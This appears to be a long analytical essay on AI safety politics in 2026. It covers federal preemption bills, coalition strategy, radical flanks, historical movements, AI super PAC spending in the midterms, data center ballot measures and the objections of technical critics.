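In June, Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, made the opposite offer in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have banned for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). States could still have regulated models after deployment, so many chatbot laws would have survived. The 260-page draft didn't mention protections for children, which Obernolte wanted to pass in separate legislation.

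In exchange, according to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft contained a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier models, with stronger enforcement. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing AI models. An AI safety group could have taken this deal and left its allies to defend the other state laws.

Prominent AI safety groups rejected the bipartisan draft AI bill, which would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His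 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the draft's effect on safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the AI safety groups expected a better deal later and had committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 ban. Most members of that alliance, such as unions and child safety groups, would never accept preemption in return for rules on catastrophic risk.

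These advertisements could be evidence of capture, since an AI safety group was using its allies' arguments to campaign against frontier rules. They could equally be a tactic, if the group wanted stronger frontier rules and picked the message most likely to delay a weak bill. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he thinks it would probably have failed anyway.

#### What happened to the trade

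Waiting did produce a better offer, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced on July 23. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of their draft. Its preemption was much narrower. States would no longer be able to place new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting, but they could keep their laws protecting minors. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the preemption clause's targets.

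AI safety groups would have received a lot in return. Large developers would have an independent audit every year, and the very largest would have to give licensed outside experts continuing access to their records. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or its use inside the company. Violating such an order could cost $10 million per day, far more than SB 53 allows. However, the definition of acceptable precautions is worrying, because the experts would judge a developer's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure most diseases could use that standard to justify great danger.

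In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing the preemption clause again. Under what she called "floor preemption", federal law would override only less protective state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. The full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

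A federal floor would remove most of the reason for a separate deal, because no partner would have to give up a strong state law. It would also give the technology industry much less of what it wants. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, so a bill that needs 60 votes will need at least four Republicans. It will then need President Trump's signature.

The children's bills advanced separately. On June 29 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act by 267 to 117. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, reports that the final version leaves stronger state protections for children in place. The House's child safety supporters therefore didn't have to trade away any AI laws.

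Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* describes Senate negotiations, reportedly led by Senator Blackburn, to accept limits on state AI regulation in exchange for a package of other bills. The package could include her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on app stores and the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. This is the clearest example from 2026 of negotiations toward a separate deal, and Blackburn had abandoned a similar deal the year before.

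Nobody had completed any of these trades by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, the White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, and Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, doubted at a December 1 panel that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

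The coalition has therefore held so far, which counts against the most pessimistic predictions. But the White House framework and both of Trahan and Obernolte's proposals left room for state laws that protect children. If those laws are safe from preemption, a parents' group that still opposes it does so mainly out of loyalty or distrust.

Putting both concerns in one bill doesn't fully solve the problem. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large AI developers in Utah to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could use, a child protection plan. Broadband Breakfast reports that it passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Even if it had become law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act could have blocked its safety plan requirement while leaving its protections for children in place.

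### Radical flanks

Partners can also damage a cause by what they say and do. A movement's most extreme members can help or hurt its moderates by changing how people treat them, which is called the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organizations received more outside money as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that one group's radical tactics could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement by making it look more reasonable by comparison.

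Leicht accepts that moderates can benefit, provided the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts AI safety groups could manage this, because few people know enough about the field to tell a policy institute from a protest group. The two may also share donors, and opponents will point that out.

The Center for AI Safety faced this problem after hiring John Sherman as its director of public engagement. Clips appeared from a podcast in which he called burning down the country's AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race between them. The center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, saying such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned of the risk to their lives.

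By acting quickly, the center created the separation that moderates need, but it also lost someone whose job was to reach people outside the field. A loose coalition would find it harder to create that separation because it can't dismiss a partner's volunteer, and its members may disagree about whether the volunteer said anything wrong.

The narrow strategy also has a radical flank. Sherman's remark was about extinction risk, and a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone has a stronger motive for violence than one who is angry about an electricity bill. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organizing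 gives frightened people something better to do. That is plausible, but one attack can't show whether organizing makes violence more or less likely.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how much of its aim a coalition can lose and still be worth building. The model multiplies a law's chance of passing by the share of the law that reduces catastrophic risk, and it assumes that the laws are equally large. The numbers here are invented.

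| Strategy | Chance of passing | Share that reduces the risk | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Broad | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Broad, with more of the aim kept | 0.35 | 0.3 | **0.105** |

The broad law is three and a half times as likely to pass, but at a share of 0.2 it is still slightly worse. At 0.3 it is clearly better. The two strategies break even at a share of 0.08 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.23. A coalition could fall below that share by losing one provision in negotiation.

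Let *p* be the chance of passing, *s* the share that reduces the risk, and *c* the extra cost of any backlash that the broad campaign causes. The broad strategy is better when:

*p*(broad) × *s*(broad) − *c* > *p*(narrow) × *s*(narrow)

The loss *c* has to be in the same units as the benefits. Suppose a scandal would lose AI safety advocates 0.2 elsewhere, perhaps because legislators stop taking their calls. A 10% chance of that scandal is an expected loss of 0.02, which reduces the broad strategy's 0.105 to 0.085, still just above 0.08. A 15% chance is an expected loss of 0.03, which reduces it to 0.075, below 0.08. The advocates bear this loss even if the law fails.

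A separate deal would lower *s*. The expected value of 0.105 falls in proportion to the chance that the partners will accept a law with nothing in it about catastrophe. The broad strategy loses its advantage once that chance exceeds about 24%, which isn't an absurd figure for a coalition whose partners have received several offers in one year.

McCoy and Leicht would choose different inputs. If McCoy is right that AI safety can't win alone, the narrow law's chance of passing might be 0.02, and the broad law would then need a share of only about 0.05. Leicht expects capture to reduce the share towards zero, and no chance of passing, however high, can make up for that. The three state laws suggest that 0.02 is too low for a state legislature. It could be about right for Congress, which hasn't passed such a law.

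The model leaves out how the first AI law will affect the next one. If an age-limit law creates a regulator that can later add tests for dangerous abilities, the law is worth more than its own provisions. In the example, an extra 0.03 of value from this effect would make the weaker broad law the better choice. If Congress feels that it has dealt with AI and moves on, the law is worth less and could even be harmful.

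### What happened to older movements

The best-known attempt to compare strategies across movements is the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), based on a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained what it had asked for. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, and groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power usually failed. A handful won acceptance but gained nothing for the people they represented, which could also happen to an AI safety group that is included in every meeting.

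Other researchers have drawn different lessons from the same 53 groups. Homer Steedly and John Foley (1979) examined several factors at once and found that groups tended to succeed more when they had specific, limited goals and when they had more allies. Jack Goldstone (1980) argued that a group's organization and tactics made little difference, and that its success depended more on national crises. Gamson disputed this. With so few groups, no statistical method can separate the causes very well. The groups also never had to deal with television or paid online creators.

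Steedly and Foley's result fits a coalition with many members and one demand, like the one behind the Statement on Superintelligence. If Goldstone is right, having a good bill ready when an incident happens may matter more than spending years building the perfect alliance. Gamson's finding about opponents is less encouraging for people who want to shut the AI companies down, since the companies would be fighting for their survival.

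The American temperance movement tried both strategies. Frances Willard led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union from 1879 until her death in 1898. Under her "Do Everything" policy, the union campaigned against alcohol and also for women's suffrage, prison reform, better working conditions and kindergartens. These causes were connected, because a wife with a violent, drunken husband had few legal rights and no vote. The union became the largest women's organization in the country, and by the early 1900s it had helped to get temperance lessons into schools in every state, but it hadn't won national prohibition.

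The Anti-Saloon League, which started in Ohio in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol. It supported politicians of either party who voted its way, even if they drank. It worked largely through Protestant churches, which gave it a large membership without taking on a long list of demands. By January 1919, enough states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to adopt it, and national prohibition began a year later.

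The League's success is weaker evidence for the narrow strategy than it looks, because the League had advantages that Willard never had. Her union had spent decades teaching children that alcohol was dangerous, and some of those children had become voters and legislators. The federal income tax of 1913 made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol. Then the First World War turned people against German-American brewers and gave Congress a reason to save grain. The League was ready to use all of this, much as Goldstone's account would suggest.

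Broad alliances also brought the partners new opponents. Brewers and distillers expected women to vote for prohibition, so they helped fund the opposition to women's suffrage. As a result, even suffragists who cared nothing about alcohol faced a wealthy opponent. Groups that work on children's privacy could face the same problem if they join a campaign to stop the development of superintelligence.

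Even the League's single demand contained an ambiguous term. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors", which some supporters had assumed meant only spirits, not beer. Congress then defined the term as any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol. The League had won the law it wanted, but it had worked harder to secure votes in legislatures than to persuade drinkers, and the country repealed prohibition in 1933.

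## Does a wider agenda win elections or make AI safety partisan?

The Anti-Saloon League could support politicians of either party because it judged them only on alcohol. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, urges people in AI safety to be almost as strict, so that neither party comes to see the cause as belonging to the other.

### The argument against a second cause

The essay's example is an astronomer who finds that an asteroid has an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She gives television interviews, testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the threat can be if she has attention to spare, and they will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

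AI safety can't avoid politics, because its supporters want governments to regulate computing power, make rich companies liable and sign treaties with rivals. The essay calls this "load-bearing" politics and everything else "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, immigration or housing in San Francisco. Each of those opinions makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who disagree. The essay recommends that safety organizations take no position on anything else and endorse candidates, if at all, only on the basis of AI safety. It also recommends that people in public-facing jobs keep their other causes to themselves and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

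This line is easy to apply to a post about zoning but much harder to apply to the fights over digital life. Preventing extinction doesn't require a law on children's chatbots, so on a strict reading such a law is a second cause. But if a chatbot bill sets up independent testing that might later cover dangerous abilities, supporting it looks like part of the mission.

Where the line falls also depends on which route to disaster a person fears most. A commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* expects AI to kill everyone, most likely after it has given a few people dictatorial power. For someone who believes that, limiting the power of companies is a necessary part of AI safety.

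### How climate change became partisan

The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became partisan despite a universal message about protecting the planet for children. The essay gives three reasons. Industries threatened by carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, were ones the left already liked. And activists weighed in on so many other causes that skeptical Republicans concluded climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

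American opinion on global warming did split by party. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) found that the gap kept widening until 2010. Among Democrats, people with more education were more concerned about warming, but among Republicans that relationship was weaker or reversed, so more information probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

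There is good evidence that industry contributed. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which fought the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. The sociologist Robert Brulle (2014) identified 91 American organizations that opposed action on climate change and estimated their combined income at a little over $900 million a year, but many of them also worked on other subjects, so they spent much less on climate.

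Politicians seem to have mattered at least as much. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's 1997 publicity campaign for Kyoto. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later analyzed decades of news coverage and found many more messages from politicians, especially Democrats, than from organized skeptics. They suggest that Republican voters were partly reacting against Democrats' messages.

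The essay's complaint about undisciplined activists has much less support. The parties were already far apart by 2009, when the House passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Only eight Republicans voted for it, even though it included no wider social program.

A decade later, the Green New Deal did combine climate policy with other causes, including guaranteed jobs, housing and health care. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced it as a resolution in February 2019. Two months earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of the idea, Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2019) surveyed voters using a description that didn't name its Democratic backers, and about 64% of Republicans supported it. By April, after the resolution and heavy coverage on Fox News, Republican support had fallen to about 44%, and the Republicans who had heard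 the most about it were the most opposed.

This helps explain why broad climate packages did well in the survey experiments on bundling, where respondents saw no party labels or hostile advertising. A wide agenda can be popular until voters associate it with one party. But the cap on emissions was narrow and became partisan too, so the evidence better supports the essay's advice to find champions in both parties than its advice to stay quiet about zoning. Staying quiet may still be sensible because it has little downside.

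The climate history suggests that who sponsors an AI safety bill can matter more than how many subjects it covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is mainly about catastrophe, but its two lead sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are among the most left-wing members of Congress. If they become the public face of the issue, Republicans may turn against it even if AI safety advocates never take up other issues, such as housing.

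### Should AI safety side with the left?

Some of the essay's commenters would welcome that association. One argues that the left already wants to restrict AI, while the right mostly talks about beating China, which speeds up the race. The commenter thinks people worried about AI safety were so averse to the left that they joined for-profit laboratories and helped them compete, and adds that they would have been warier of commercial motives if they had joined the left instead.

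The essay's author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, so an alliance would tie the safety movement to people who reject its main premise. The author also pointed to Republicans who worry about AI, including Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis, and noted that a Republican would be president until at least 2028. After the November elections, a Republican president still signs bills.

Another commenter thinks the climate comparison is too simple, because many right-wing movements have environmental aims. The commenter cites Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters are almost evenly divided over climate action. This is a fair warning against assuming that American party lines apply everywhere. The commenter also suggests that AI safety could split nationalists from internationalists. Sanders and Bannon already disagree about China in roughly that way.

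### What the AI money bought in 2026

The November 2026 midterms were the first general election with large sums of AI money on several sides. The money went mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million in reported spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $44.4 million from the AI safety and AI populist groups and $27.9 million from their opponents.

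The groups' own totals are higher. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First, a pro-regulation network, says it spent more than $63 million, and its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. By either count, the side that wanted regulation spent more. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but belongs to neither network, spent more than $445 million.

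| Network | Main donors | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Public First (AI safety) | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (AI populist) | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All the candidates they targeted lost |

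The success rates are misleading because the networks chose different kinds of races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. According to Gage, it entered three competitive general elections and lost all three. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in the state. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

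Public First followed something like the essay's advice. It wanted both parties to take up the issue and had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. The Democrats it backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Scott Wiener in California. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, and Gage names four defeated House candidates and one exception, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

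As a result, a network trying to build support in both parties now has many more allies in one of them. That doesn't show that Republican voters rejected AI safety, because it was a terrible year for Republicans in general, with Democrats flipping more than 40 House seats.

The AI populists had the most impressive record. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance five, and Gage reports that all 11 targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the list covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. If the Democratic wave alone gave each of those nine an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The chance would be higher in a real wave, which moves many races together. A perfect record is therefore weak evidence that the groups' spending worked.

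The wave can't explain the defeat of the one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California. He lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom Guardrails Alliance supported with $300,000, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But this is only one race, and the result could have other explanations, such as the candidates themselves.

### Two Democratic primaries

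Most of the AI money went into primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis, published days before the election, which found that the two largest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The biggest of these fights was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June, so the AI safety side failed to elect one of its most useful legislators even with almost twice the outside money. An industry group could reasonably hope that his loss would discourage other state lawmakers from backing similar laws.

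However, the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. The network also lost donor support. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from it.

In North Carolina, the two movements that would have to form a broad coalition opposed each other. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee narrowly won in March. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites this race as an example of how hard the coalition may be to hold together. It also mentions Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety laws and whose rivals for a House seat included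 a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez.

The North Carolina choice was understandable, because Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and a network that wants AI laws has reason to keep a friendly incumbent. But later that month, Sanders told reporters that AI could threaten "our very survival as human beings", and in September he introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. AI safety donors had spent money against the candidate he backed months before he became the Senate's most prominent supporter of their most ambitious demand.

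### Data centers on the ballot

The clearest result of the election was in local measures. Three days after the election, Gage counted 41 measures across ten states and found that voters had gone against data centers in 40 of them. A later count in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) covers 47 measures, with 44 against data centers, one in favor and two still undecided. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of under a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

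Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77% of voters on these measures favored some kind of restriction. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center.

Still, the number of voters was small. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes on all the local measures combined, about as many as in a single House race. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where a statewide group called Conserve Ohio had helped more than a dozen communities draft them, so they were not 21 independent tests of public opinion. Also, communities where people were content with their data centers had no reason to hold a vote.

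The voters also said little about advanced AI. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who wouldn't tell them about projects. A national survey from August, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), asked people to explain their views of data centers in their own words. Concern about the environment came up in 28% of answers, and broad distrust of AI or its industry in 13%. AI safety campaigners could probably appeal to that 13%, but they would have to persuade most of the others that AI itself was the problem.

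WVXU expects the measures to make future building harder in Ohio but have little effect on projects that already have permits. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centers in Malaysia. Nobody has shown that the votes caused the expansion, but it illustrates how total computing power can keep growing while American towns reject new data centers.

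### Did AI decide any of these elections?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A column in The Blaze (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena survey that ranked the issue 19th. The column took that figure from Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and has an interest in a low ranking, but other polls also found the issue to be a low priority. The Cato Institute reports that in October, under 1% of the electorate called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote. Gallup ranked the issue 10th of 11, ahead of only climate change.

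These results are compatible, as September's polls were, because only a ranking question requires voters to weigh AI against other issues. The 56% seems to reflect a general mood more than local fights, since the share calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor was similar in Ohio (55%), which had by far the most ballot measures, and Mississippi (53%).

The economy and President Trump are simpler explanations for the overall result. In an AP survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

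One advocacy group claimed that Democrats had a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But voters in the NBC exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026), so their advantage on data centers doesn't show that the issue changed how people voted.

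The best evidence of an effect comes from the August survey. Opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes, or people may have chosen a Democrat for other reasons and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

Lists of winners don't show whether a wider agenda wins elections either. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who wanted a federal data center moratorium, 17 of whom flipped seats. But we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many candidates who wanted one lost. Kovacevich observes that Democrats running for governor did better if they did not support data center bans. Those Democrats may have been running in states that were easier to win, so their position on bans may not explain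 the difference.

Andrews's victory in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, is probably the best single example in favor of the broad strategy. She attacked her opponent over data centers and also campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). At the least, a wide technology agenda didn't stop a Democrat from winning there. But Democrats also won the governorship of Texas in the same election, for the first time in more than 30 years, so hers wasn't the only unusual result in 2026.

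### Did any winner campaign on a risk pathway?

No prominent winner seems to have campaigned mainly on loss of control over AI, biological weapons or a seizure of power by a small group. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found ads about technology in 136 races for Congress or governor. Most of the ads linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption, and a few warned about the dangers of AI.

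The study would have missed some advertisements about catastrophe, because its search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online" but nothing on extinction or weapons. If catastrophe had been a major theme of the campaign, though, other reporting would probably have mentioned it.

The AI safety network didn't make the argument itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), both networks ran generic advertisements that were hardly about AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Such advertisements can be a sensible way to elect a friendly candidate, but they give her no mandate to regulate AI, and her voters won't notice if she never does.

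Some winners had worked on laws closer to a risk pathway. Wiener wrote SB 53, which covers loss of control. But he won in San Francisco, and a Democrat's victory there is weak evidence of how his record would do elsewhere. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign in a competitive Colorado district. However, the 2024 Colorado law he sponsored was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so his victory is better evidence for the appeal of AI regulation in general.

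Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, saying that technology executives were building bunkers while warning about what they were creating. He made extinction part of an argument about the selfishness of the rich, much as an AI populist would. This may be the most natural way for the subject to enter an American campaign, but it gives listeners no particular reason to want tests of whether a model can escape.

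### Is AI safety becoming partisan?

Democratic politicians have taken up the wider fight more than Republicans have. Tech Oversight counted 125 Democratic campaigns with advertisements about technology and 28 Republican ones. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

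By late 2026, data centers had become a partisan issue in Congress, but AI safety had not. This is good evidence for keeping the two apart, at least in Washington. A Republican senator can support testing for dangerous models without defying her party, but she would have to defy it if the same bill also stopped data center construction.

Ordinary voters are less divided. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll also opposed one, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Public opinion on climate change suggests that voters could become more divided if the parties' leaders keep sending opposite messages.

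Proposals since the election have mostly followed the campaign's themes. Casar said the new House majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Sanders has used the local votes to argue for a national ban on new data centers. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised an immediate statewide moratorium, while Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, proposed a conditional one. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Those standards could cover dangerous abilities, depending on who writes them.

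Some politicians in both parties are harder to classify. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Public First supported Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Her bill addresses a specific risk more directly than most of the winning Democrats' proposals.

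Republicans like her matter because Democrats alone can't reach 60 votes in the Senate. Ricketts, the only Republican Gage lists as a success for Public First, is a senator and might supply one of the missing votes. An advertisement in Tech Oversight's collection attacked him in the same race for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

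## What do technical critics who doubt imminent transformative AI object to?

AI safety bills also have opponents who aren't seeking money or favors from the technology industry. Some study AI for a living and think superintelligence is decades away or a fantasy. A legislator who wants a reason to vote no can quote them. Several have also spent years in the fights over digital life, so AI safety advocates who join those fights will meet them as possible allies.

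### Who the critics are

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the view of AI as a separate species that could become superintelligent and act on its own. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and denies that he and Kapoor are AI skeptics. They expect AI to be transformative, but they think the transformation will take decades. They would require AI companies to disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and they want much more public spending on defenses against cyber and biological attacks. They oppose most limits on which models a company may release.

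Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are too unreliable to become generally intelligent. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in September he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was generally intelligent. Yet he wants more regulation than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and asked a Senate committee for safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs. He sees unreliability as a reason to regulate, because companies are giving millions of people systems they can't control.

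The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much more doubtful. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats "AI" as a marketing term for several kinds of automation. They think promises and warnings about superintelligence both make AI companies look more powerful than they are. In 2023, Bender and three other researchers responded to the pause letter by demanding that companies disclose their training data, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for their products' output. When the fear of extinction returned to the news in September 2026, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters treated industry insiders as the experts and ignored the industry's critics or labeled them skeptics.

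These critics also disagree with one another. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that worried AI researchers believe what they say, which weakens the theory that their warnings are marketing, but he sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, says nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts extinction from AI in the same category as an alien landing, although he has suggested that AI may already be generally intelligent. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, urges educators to reject even Narayanan and Kapoor's label.

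How capable a person expects AI to become is therefore a poor guide to which laws she wants. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI deeply wrong but says their policies may be right. Its author argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Slow adoption and unreliable agents

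The most widely shared objection is that the risk pathways depend on capabilities and speeds nobody has demonstrated. Narayanan gives the most detailed version, dividing the route from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Companies improve their models, then build products on them, and early users experiment. Finally, organizations rebuild their work around the new tool, which he expects to take decades. When electricity reached factories, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator. They took about 40 years to work out that it was better to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers.

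He also separates capability from reliability. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. If it fails at random 30% of the time, the company has to check everything. The benchmarks his team examined give both agents the same score. The team measured reliability by whether an agent behaves consistently, handles small changes, detects its own failures and fails in ways people can repair. Across roughly two years of models from three leading companies, capability rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

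Narayanan objects that a company could use "recursive self-improvement", the usual answer to arguments that progress will be slow, to describe two very different achievements. An AI system might have automatically tried thousands of small changes to its design and kept the ones that worked, which software has done for years. Or it might have replaced the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Even the second achievement wouldn't cure cancer by itself, because clinical trials can need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

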